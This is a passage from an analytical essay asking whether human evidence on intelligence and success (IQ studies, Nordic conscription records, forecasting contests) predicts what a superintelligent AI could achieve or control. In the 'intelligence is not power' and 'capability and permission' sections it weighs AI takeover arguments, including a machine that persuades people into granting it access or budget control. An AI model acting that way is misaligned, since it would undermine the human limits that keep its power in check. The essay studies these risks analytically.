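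Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had made this error by working out the correction from studies that tested applicants before hiring, then applying it to every study. In about 80% of the studies, the people tested already had the job. One reviewer of the 2022 article asked why nobody had published it forty years earlier. Some practitioners told Sackett and colleagues that they had never been able to match the old, higher figures in their own companies.

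Critics reply that the new estimate is too low, because it leaves most studies uncorrected and doesn't account for how complex each job is. An employer who hires on school grades selects partly on ability, even without a test, but Sackett and colleagues calculate that this indirect selection usually narrows the range of ability among the people hired only slightly. The two sides disagree about the size of the correlation, but neither thinks it is zero.

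Measurement error also makes correlations look weaker. If half the variation in supervisors' ratings were noise, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.28. The estimates in the table correct for noise in the ratings but not in the ability test, because employers have to use the test scores as they are. The estimates therefore slightly understate how much ability itself matters.

General ability is also no longer the best single predictor of job performance. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions, correlate with performance at 0.42, and tests of job knowledge at 0.40. The correlation between ability and performance also varies between workplaces, and in about one in ten it is below 0.13.

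### Science and invention

Supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of rare achievements, such as founding a field or inventing a new kind of machine. The best-known attempt to study such achievements is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971 at Johns Hopkins University. It looked for children of about thirteen in the top 1% of ability. Nearly all of them would get full marks on a test for their own age, so SMPY used university entrance exams meant for pupils several years older.

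Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,975 of these children for twenty years to see whether differences within the top 1% still predicted doctorates, income, patents and tenure at one of the fifty leading American universities. By 33, the quarter who had scored highest on one test at thirteen had earned more doctorates and patents than the lowest-scoring quarter, and more of them had got tenure. If ability follows a bell curve, the two groups differed by about eleven IQ points, with averages of about 147 and 136.

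But most of these people did not become eminent. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports on 1,650 SMPY participants about forty years after their tests. Of these, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were attorneys at major firms or organisations. These rates are far above the general population's, but at least 91% of the group held none of these positions.

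*When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) reports on an even more selective group, 259 people with IQs of 160 or more whom Duke University had identified in early adolescence. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 9% held patents and 7.5% had tenure. But only 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university, almost the same as the 4.1% in the much less selective SMPY group.

This comparison is too rough to show that ability stops mattering somewhere inside the top 1%. The Duke group was more than ten years younger and entered a different job market. Also, 4.3% of 259 is only eleven people, so the true rate for people like them could be between about 2% and 8%.

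SMPY has another weakness as evidence about what causes success. Nature (2016) reports that Stanley wanted to nurture bright children as well as study them, and that many of today's leading innovators attended enrichment programmes such as the one he founded. If the highest scorers got the most encouragement, some of their later success came from it.

Finnish records avoid this problem because they cover ordinary men. Finland conscripts men, and about 80% of native-born men born between 1962 and 1979 took the army's ability test in their first weeks of service. The economist Philippe Aghion and three co-authors linked the test results to patent records. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) reports their finding that about 7% of the men with the highest score on the visual reasoning part had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the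 median.

Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes a study that compares IQ with other characteristics as predictors of people's occupations. IQ accounts for 66% of the variation that the study's model explains in who becomes an inventor, and parents' education for 16%. For doctors and lawyers, parents' education accounts for the largest share, at 40% and 53% respectively. These percentages exclude the variation that the model doesn't explain, which is most of it for something as rare as invention. But the contrast between occupations is informative, because people need a degree to work as a doctor but not to patent an invention.

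### Family background

Even in Finland, where university is free and incomes are fairly equal, someone whose father was at the very top of the income distribution was about ten times as likely to become an inventor as someone whose father was at the bottom, according to VoxEU's *The social origins and IQ of inventors*. If rich families give their children both higher test scores and better chances of inventing something, part of the link between ability and invention comes from family background rather than ability.

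One way to deal with this is to compare people with similar parents. *Parental Education and Invention*, by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, did this with data on 1.45 million Finns and found that parents' income matters much less after accounting for parents' education. But educated parents may pass on genes that affect ability, so holding parents' education fixed can also hide some real differences in ability.

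Comparing siblings is usually better, because they grow up in the same family. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) compared Swedish local politicians with their brothers, using scores from the ability test that nearly all Swedish men once took for military service. Elected politicians scored higher than both the average man and their own brothers. The gap with their brothers was 70% as large as the gap with the population.

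Family background therefore can't explain most of the difference. It may not explain the other 30% either, because brothers share many genes and an able man's brother tends to be able too. Comparing brothers still doesn't prove that ability causes the difference, since brothers can also differ in health, ambition or friends.

Family background matters more in some careers than in others. The fathers of elected Swedish councillors had almost the same spread of incomes as the whole population. Doctors and the heads of large companies came from high-income families much more often than councillors did.

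### Income at the top

Many studies have found that abler people earn more on average. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the test scores and wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the population average, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Keuschnigg et al. wrote that extreme success at work is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

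Neighbouring Finland and Norway don't show this plateau. In *Steeper at the Top*, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) analysed more than 350,000 men in each country and found that the link between ability and earnings was strongest among the highest earners. The top 1% of earners scored about one SD higher than men with median earnings, who scored about half an SD higher than the bottom 1%. Almost none of the top earners had low scores.

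In Terviö's earlier Finnish draft, men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile of ability. Those at the 90th percentile were at the 68th, and those in the top 1% were at the 80th.

The Finnish and Swedish curves differ among the top tenth of earners but look nearly identical below it. Terviö considers several explanations but calls the reason a mystery. Men who expect a good career anyway might not try hard on an army test, and this could be more common in Sweden. Or rich people in one country might take more of their income as profits and share gains, which don't count as wages. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that ability predicts Swedes' capital income much better than their labour earnings, so a study of wages alone misses some of what able Swedes gain.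 But leaving entrepreneurs' income out of the Finnish data made little difference.

In the Finnish and Norwegian results, the top earners' average ability is at the 80th percentile, so millions of less well-paid people are at least as able as the typical top earner. The results therefore also don't show that top earners are geniuses. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), links them to his earlier claim that the top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart.

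Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it doesn't refute the third premise. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the average ability of people at each wage, whereas the premise is about the average achievement of people at each level of ability. The first average can level off even if the second keeps rising.

Suppose each extra IQ point adds €500 a year to a man's salary, and a lottery gives one man in a hundred a job that pays a million euros more. The top 1% of earners would then be the lottery winners, whose average IQ would be 100, lower than that of the well-paid men just below them. But an extra IQ point would still add €500 a year to every man's salary, including the winners'.

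Terviö examined how average earnings vary with ability in the Finnish data, which is the direction the premise requires, and found that they rose across the whole ability range. Men's earnings rank rose almost in a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, and slightly more steeply above that.

### Thresholds and the choice of units

Supporters of the common belief that intelligence stops helping past a certain point often cite an example that doesn't show this. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* cites researchers who put that point at an IQ of about 120. The example comes from the psychologist Lewis Terman, who followed a group of gifted children from the 1920s on. His tests excluded two boys, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who later won Nobel Prizes. But far more children scored below Terman's cut-off than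 above it, and any test misclassifies a few people, so a few prizes among the excluded children could be expected even if higher ability kept helping. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* suggests that the belief is attractive partly because it implies that most people could be highly creative.

The broadest test of whether more ability eventually stops helping used four long-running studies that together followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, some since 1957. For most outcomes in education, work, health and social life, more ability in youth went with better results later. Correlations ranged from almost zero to about 0.5, and nearly all the relationships were close to straight lines. Allowing for a curve typically explained only another 0.1% of the variation. The data showed no threshold above which more ability stopped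 helping, and no sign that it did harm.

This is strong evidence against a threshold at 120, because about one person in eleven scores that high, but it is weak evidence about very high IQs. A representative sample of 48,558 people should include about 66 with an IQ of 145 or more, and only one or two of them would have an IQ of 160 or more. Those few people could do much better or worse than the straight line predicts without visibly changing the fit. SMPY covers that range better, and the differences it found within the top 1% also count against a threshold.

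Whether the line is straight or gets steeper depends partly on whether we measure gains in percentage points or as ratios. In the Finnish data, the highest scorers on the visual test were about 2.8 SDs above the average man in the bottom half, and at least seven times as likely to be inventors. That is roughly what we would expect if each added SD doubled the chance of inventing something. Going from average ability to one SD above would then raise the chance from 1.75% to 3.5%, and the next SD would raise it to 7%. The second step would add twice as many percentage points as the first, even though both steps double the chance.

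The shape of the earnings curve also depends on the scale. Terviö's curve steepens more at the top when earnings are measured in euros than when they are measured by rank, because the euro gaps between neighbouring ranks are largest there. The stronger version of the fourth premise, which says that each added step of ability brings at least as much achievement as the one before, can therefore be true in euros and false in ranks for the same men. The ability scale has the same problem, because IQ points are spaced to fit a bell curve.

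### Chief executives and politicians

Intelligence seems to bring people power over companies and countries less reliably than it brings them patents. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used Swedish conscription test scores from age 18 for 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 later became chief executives. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114.

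Men in the top 4% of ability were about five times as likely as other men to become the head of a large company, but they made up only 17% of such heads.

The military also had a psychologist interview each conscript and rate qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. This rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than cognitive ability did, and height was also a predictor. On all three traits combined, the median head of a large company was in the top 5% of men. But for every head of a large company, there were more than a hundred managers who scored above this median and never got such a job during the seven years of the study. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies receive.

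Dal Bó and colleagues used similar records to compare politicians with other professions. Both scores cover only men and run from 1 to 9. The average man gets about 5, and each point is half an SD, or 7.5 IQ points.

| Group in 2011 | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Average earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| University economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
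| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |

Politicians score well above the public in ability. Over six elections, mayors averaged 0.68 SDs above the population and members of parliament 0.84, and the average rose at each level from candidate to councillor to mayor to member of parliament. But the people with more power or pay don't always score higher. Doctors outscore the politicians who make the laws they work under, and university economists outscore company heads who earn more than three times as much.

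### The argument that intelligence is not power

Some writers on AI conclude from facts like these that if the cleverest people don't run the world, a machine that is cleverer still may not either.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman developed this argument in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They doubt that a machine could outmanoeuvre humanity through better long-term strategy. The world is chaotic, so the further ahead someone plans, the more the result depends on events nobody could have foreseen, and the less extra thinking helps. This would explain why successful leaders are rarely the best analysts. Barak and Edelman expect machines to be far better than people at tasks with short horizons and quick feedback. But people could use such machines as tools, which would reduce the advantage of a machine with long-term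 plans of its own.

The Swedish data seem to support them. Adams and colleagues found that the three traits predict how companies perform even less well than they predict the careers of the people who run those companies. But range restriction affects this result, because chief executives are already a selected group. Competition between companies can also hide the effect of talent. If the largest companies hire the best managers and pay them what they are worth, a company with a more able chief executive need not be more profitable than its rivals. We would expect this finding if ability matters little to strategy, but it could also occur if ability matters a lot.

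### Small differences between rivals

One reply is that the people in these comparisons are too similar for the result to tell us much. Doctors score one point higher than members of parliament, a gap of about eight IQ points. A person's interests, contacts and choice of career can easily outweigh a gap that size. Many doctors have never tried to enter parliament, so the table reflects which jobs people want as well as which jobs they can get.

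The most able person would rarely be the most powerful, even if ability mattered a good deal. Suppose power could be measured, followed a bell curve, and correlated with ability at 0.3 in a population of a million. The most able person would be about 4.9 SDs above average in ability but, on average, only about 1.5 SDs above average in power. Around 70,000 people would be above that level of power. The most powerful person would have an expected IQ of about 122, or about 137 if the correlation were 0.5.

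Ability can therefore affect power even though clever people don't rule, and the Swedish data suggest that it does. But if the differences between people are too small to show that intelligence doesn't bring power, supporters of the inference can't use them to show that a much greater intelligence would bring a great deal of it.

### Competition for fixed prizes

Studies of who gets to the top measure gains that come at other people's expense, so the gains cancel out when we add everyone up. For example, the Swedish parliament has 349 seats. A Swede who alone gained 15 IQ points might have a much better chance of winning one, but only because someone else would lose it. If every Swede gained 15 points, no candidate would have a better chance than before, because the number of seats would be the same.

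Other achievements aren't limited in this way. One chemist's discovery doesn't take a place from another chemist, and it may make the next discovery easier. Studies of individuals can miss most of the benefit of such achievements. If someone invents a cheaper battery, a study of earnings counts the inventor's income but not the money that millions of buyers save.

Comparisons between countries come closer to measuring the total effect. *Critical malnutrition thresholds and educational system constraints in Sub-Saharan Africa* cites a finding by the economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann that countries whose people score one SD higher on tests of cognitive skills grow one to two percentage points faster per year. Over thirty years, that would make a country about a third to four fifths richer than it would otherwise have been. Such comparisons are much less reliable than a study of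 brothers, because countries with high scores also tend to have better health and more effective governments, and because growth pays for schools. If even half of the link is causal, the total gain from higher skills is still large.

This reply therefore weakens the sceptics' case in science and the enthusiasts' case in politics and business. A machine slightly better than every human trader might earn its owner a fortune without making the world much richer, since most of the profit would otherwise have gone to other traders. Any cures found by a machine slightly better than every medical researcher would not be taken from anyone else.

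### What counts as clever

Yudkowsky objects to using clever individuals as a guide to superintelligence at all. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of 120. He agreed that success takes more than book learning, but pointed out that persuasion, enthusiasm and social skill also come from the brain. On this view, much of the chief executive's intelligence doesn't show up on an IQ test, so the executive isn't an example of power without intelligence.

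Yudkowsky and Soares use the word in the same broad way in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. The tasks they imagine machines mastering include scientific discovery, social manipulation and strategic planning. The professor's lack of influence is weak evidence about a machine that is also better than any politician at winning people over.

The Swedish evidence partly supports this. The psychologist's rating covers some of the qualities that Yudkowsky had in mind, and adding it, along with height, moves the median head of a large company from the top 17% of men to the top 5%. But this doesn't explain why many managers with better combinations of these traits don't hold such jobs. A shortage of top jobs can't fully explain it, because if only these traits counted, the jobs would go to the men with the best combinations. Contacts, ambition, luck or skills that nobody measured must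 also matter. Adams and colleagues favour unmeasured skills, which would help Yudkowsky's case, but their data can't rule out the other explanations.

Researchers measured the ability of the inventors and the high earners with IQ-type tests. Someone who dismisses the example of the powerless professor because IQ tests miss most of what makes people effective therefore can't use the inventors and high earners as evidence.

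### Capability and permission

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Technology and institutions have made people vastly more powerful since prehistoric times, although their brains have changed little. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that machines would far outdo people at relatively few mental tasks and would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion. But the distinction between capability and power doesn't depend on those predictions. However capable a system is, people decide what it may do without approval and which accounts and equipment it can use, so they can try to limit its power.

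Every man in the Swedish records could own property, sign contracts, start a company and stand for parliament, so the studies measure only how much ability helps people who already have those rights. A machine starts without them, so even one more able than any chief executive could have less power than a shopkeeper.

That limits what a machine can do by itself, but only as long as people maintain the limit. A company that could earn more by giving its system control of a budget has a reason to do so, and its competitors then have a reason to follow. A persuasive machine might also talk people into giving it access. We can't estimate how likely either is from the conscription studies, because conscripts could open bank accounts without having to persuade anyone to let them.

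## Extending human evidence beyond the ablest people

The fourth premise is that the relation between ability and achievement continues past the most able person, where there are no data. Any estimate of what a superintelligence could achieve depends on the shape of the relation in that range, but several very different shapes fit the human data about equally well.

### Three curves that agree about people

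Suppose people of average ability make one useful invention in a lifetime, on average, and people two SDs above them make two. If z is a person's ability in SDs above the average, each of these formulas fits:

- a straight line, 1 + z/2
- an exponential curve, 2^(z/2), which doubles every two SDs
- a curve that levels off, 3/(1 + 2 × 2^(−z)), which gets ever closer to 3 but never reaches it

| SDs above average | Straight line | Exponential | Levelling off |
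|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | 3.0 |

The curves differ by at most 0.09 inventions between the average and two SDs above it. At ten SDs above the average, the exponential curve gives more than ten times as many inventions as the one that levels off.

The straight line and the levelling curve are especially hard to tell apart. At an IQ of about 122, they give 1.750 and 1.757 inventions. If people of equal ability differ in their number of inventions with an SD of 1, researchers would need more than 70,000 people with that IQ to detect the difference reliably. The curves do separate further out, at three SDs above the average and also well below it, so a huge study could rule out some of them. But no study could rule out a line that runs straight up to seven SDs and is flat from there on, because nobody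 lives beyond that point. The nearly straight lines that researchers found in the long-running American and British studies therefore tell us little about ten SDs. (IQ points have no clear meaning that far up, but a perfect scale wouldn't remove the problem.)

Engineers can extrapolate when they know why a pattern holds. A spring might stretch one centimetre per kilogram in tests with up to five kilograms. These measurements don't show whether it will stretch fifty centimetres under fifty kilograms or bend out of shape, but an engineer who knows the type and thickness of the steel can work it out. Extrapolating from differences in human intelligence similarly depends on knowledge of the task.

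### Ceilings

Noughts and crosses, like checkers, ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. But it has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so most children work out how to play it perfectly, and a superintelligence could only draw against them. These children have reached the game's ceiling, meaning the best performance possible for any mind.

People have also come close to ceilings in harder tasks. Sorting a million items by comparing two at a time takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s that students learn in their first programming courses, needs at most 19 million. A superintelligence restricted to such comparisons could reduce that number by less than 3%. It might find faster hardware or a way to avoid sorting the list, but those are different tasks.

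For most tasks that matter, such as curing cancer or running a company, nobody knows the limit on performance. Even a known limit can seem near or far depending on the unit of measurement. If a radiologist reads 98% of scans correctly, a machine can improve on that by at most two percentage points, but that improvement would reduce the number of misread scans from twenty in a thousand to none.

In a contest, the most a player can gain also depends on the opponent. A perfect noughts and crosses player can beat a careless child, and one that knows which mistakes the child tends to make will win more often. So the most a machine could gain from negotiating with people depends partly on how many mistakes people make.

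### Limits on prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they make a forecast useless. Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of 0.1°C that doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 5°C. The forecast then lasts about eleven days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would add twenty days, because the error would need ten more doublings to reach 5°C (2^10 is about 1,000). Another thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty, and a forecast for a year ahead would require a starting error of less than 10^−54 of a degree.

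The two-day doubling time is an assumption, but with any fixed doubling time, multiplying the precision only adds days to the forecast. A cleverer forecaster could correct mistakes in the equations but couldn't work out the missing measurements by reasoning better.

A limit on prediction doesn't limit achievement to the same degree, though. A gambler who wins 52% of even-money bets can hardly predict any single bet, but has an 89% chance of being ahead after a thousand of them. People also don't have to predict problems they can correct for later. A ship's captain can't forecast every wave between Lisbon and New York, but can still get there by adjusting the course. So a chaotic world is a serious obstacle for a machine that needs one long plan to work exactly, but less of one for a machine that acts often and adapts quickly.

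### Experiments, data and time

Thinking is only part of most work. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four of them spent thinking and six spent waiting while cells grow and patients respond. Thinking ten times as fast would cut the total to 6.4 years. Thinking a thousand times as fast would cut it to just over six years, which saves less than five months more, because the waiting would take as long as before.

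Better thinking can also make some experiments unnecessary. If the six years consist of three two-year trials, and the first two fail because the researchers chose the wrong molecule, a better chemist might choose the right one first and save four years. How much a superintelligence could speed up medicine therefore depends on how many failures were foreseeable from what was already known.

### Sotala on expertise

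Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) is the fullest attempt to reason from human expertise to superintelligence. Sotala was responding to writers who argued that the world's unpredictability limits how useful intelligence can be. One of them, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, held that beyond a certain time frame things become "too misty to compute any more", and that further computing power doesn't help (quoted in an early draft, Sotala 2016).

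Sotala replies that even if such limits exist, people may be far from them. To judge how much room for improvement is left, Sotala treats expertise as the ability to predict which actions will best further one's goals, and asks how much better than people a machine could become at learning to make these predictions from small amounts of data.

Human experts judge situations largely by recognising patterns. The psychologist Gary Klein described a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was strangely quiet and hotter than a small fire should have made it. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Then the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, which he hadn't known existed.

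Klein trusted expert intuition, while another line of research showed that experts make predictable mistakes. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a leading figure in that research, agreed on when intuition deserves trust. The domain must have "high validity", meaning stable relationships between cues an expert can identify and what happens next. The expert must also have practiced for a long time with quick, clear feedback. They judged validity to be fairly high in firefighting and medicine, and almost absent in predicting the prices of individual stocks or long-term political events. Poker and warfare are valid but uncertain, since good moves improve the odds without guaranteeing success.

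These conditions help explain why experience improves performance much more in some jobs than in others. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a different question each time and may never learn the answer. An earlier review that Sotala cites lists weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly.

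If no available cue predicts an outcome, talent won't help, so low validity limits machines too. But Sotala points out that validity also depends on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory. People's failure to predict something is therefore only weak evidence that it can't be predicted. Their failure at tasks where they had too little feedback is also weak evidence, because a machine could get more. For example, it could test its predictions of human behaviour against millions of recorded conversations.

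### Superforecasters

Sotala's main evidence that people are not close to the limits of prediction comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Greece leaving the European Union by a certain date. The project called its best participants "superforecasters", and most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects.

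The project graded forecasts by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to each possible outcome, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the errors are 0.2 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", so the score is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.28. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. A forecaster who is always 85% sure, and right 85% of the time, would score about 0.25; if both figures were 75%, the score would be about 0.37. Superforecasters' forecasts 300 days before an event were also more accurate than other participants' forecasts at 100 days.

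Sotala also repeats the well-known claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret data. No official figures exist, and Sotala warns that the claim rests on what one participant told a newspaper columnist.

The first-year gap is partly luck, because the project selected superforecasters for having done well. But luck can't be the main explanation, since they did even better in the second year, scoring 0.07, though some of that improvement may be due to easier questions. So skill makes a large difference in a domain that many people considered hopeless.

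### From superforecasters to machines

Sotala then asks what limits the superforecasters. According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps, possibly because working memory can't hold more. In one of Klein's examples, a professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would react to the end of socialism by considering inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less skilled experts named only the first two and relied mostly on their political views.

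Superforecasters considered more possibilities than that, but one still summed up a long discussion of Saudi oil policy as "felt no-ish, 80%". A computer model can have thousands of variables, and a machine could investigate many possibilities in parallel and combine the results. Forecasters working in teams beat those working alone by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year, even though they could share what they knew only as fast as they could read and write.

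Superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than other participants, yet they were much more accurate. Sotala infers that moderately larger simulations might drastically increase what a machine can do.

Sotala also argues that it would be a surprising coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful exactly at the human limit. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals all limit human intelligence, but none of them has anything to do with how useful more intelligence would be.

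The argument from coincidence is good evidence that performance somewhat better than the ablest people's is possible, at least in tasks as open-ended as science. But it doesn't show how much better, and Sotala accepts that returns could have been diminishing all along. The forecasting results don't show how much either. Suppose a machine is as far above superforecasters as they are above the other participants. If skill multiplies the range of a forecast, the machine might forecast 900 days ahead. If skill adds days, as it does in the weather example, the range might be 500 days. If the range levels off, it might be only slightly more than 300. Sotala notes that accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away, which is consistent with all three answers.

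It also matters why superforecasters do better. They may just make fewer mistakes. For example, they distinguish carefully between a 3% and a 4% chance, and their forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 5%. Gains of this kind run out when there are no mistakes left to avoid, as in noughts and crosses. Understanding more causes could keep improving forecasts for much longer, but working out how a thousand variables interact also requires enough data, and there have been few revolutions or oil crises to learn from. The comparison between three variables and two is a single anecdote, and the professor probably knew more about economics in general.

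Sotala's conclusions became more cautious between versions. The 2016 draft called it plausible that AI could become a dominant actor within days or weeks. The revised abstract says only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and the revised text calls the size of a machine's predictive advantage "unclear".

### AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters can now test part of this argument, because AI systems answer the same kinds of questions as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such test, ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and generates others from databases. Nobody knows the outcomes when the systems answer, so the systems can't have memorised them in training.

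In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of AI systems. Nine months later, several AI systems had closed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time.

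Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared machines that kept improving with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The criticism is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by having a team of professional forecasters compete with the best AI systems every season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's scores against the professionals. Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

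| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) withdrew his claim from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it.

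Machines have therefore roughly matched the best human forecasters, which supports Sotala's view that they can learn this kind of judgement, but they haven't yet shown that they can do much better. In mathematics, by contrast, AI has solved famous open problems. One explanation for the difference is that superforecasters already answer such forecasting questions almost as accurately as possible.

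A comparison with betting markets fits that explanation. On ForecastBench, forecasters see the current market price when they answer a market question. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, compared 527 human and AI forecasters with those prices. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price. None beat it by more than luck could explain, given the number of forecasters. The price may already reflect nearly everything that anyone could know, or better forecasters than those tested might still beat it.

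To decide between these explanations, we would need to know the best possible score. That is as uncertain here as it is for pretraining loss, because nobody knows the true odds of real events. If every event had a 90% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster would average 0.18 on Tetlock's scale, because one event in ten would not happen. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes the similar point that forecasters can only be compared with each other, since anyone can be right every time on questions as easy as whether the sun will rise.

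The tests also leave out conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the open problems. They matter most for Sotala's argument because a mind choosing between actions has to predict what would follow from each. They are hard to grade because only one of the actions happens.

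### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, borrows the economic concept of marginal return, the benefit of adding one more unit of something. More pilots are valuable to an air force with plenty of planes, but once every plane has a pilot, another one adds little. Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and over what period.

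Amodei's essay imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs in millions of copies and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. Its effect would depend on what each task needs besides intelligence, and he lists five factors that could limit what intelligence can achieve.

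| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Whether intelligence could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time | Partly, if tests in glassware replace tests on animals |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories but too little data from particle accelerators | Partly, by building a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic | Only slightly |
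| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits | Partly, by improving the trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

Amodei expects these factors to matter most at first, and less as AI finds ways around them. He thinks AI will probably be used to improve AI, but that this will affect the rest of science less than people imagine, because the same factors will still limit progress.

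In biology he expects high returns. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or read them, drives more than half of all progress. Amodei believes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and he offers evidence from human scientists:

- A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill.
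- Many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
- Successful projects often had little money, so ingenuity must have mattered more than resources.

From this he predicts fifty to a hundred years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year, but open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. A thousand years of progress in ten is the same rate as a hundred in one, but it leaves more time for experiments that have to follow one another. If a discovery needs four one-year experiments in a row, no number of geniuses can make it in one year, but in five years they could make thousands of such discoveries in parallel.

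The evidence from human scientists is weaker than it looks. A biologist who has made one great discovery gets more money, better students and first choice of collaborators, so they would be more likely to make another even if they were no more able than their rivals. Discoveries also look easier in hindsight, because nobody counts the forgotten findings from the 1980s that clever people examined and found no use for.

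But Amodei's prediction needs less extrapolation than most, because it relies mainly on very many minds that work fast and are somewhat better than the best scientists. It depends little on what happens at ten SDs, so we can learn little from it about what a mind far above a Nobel Prize winner could add.

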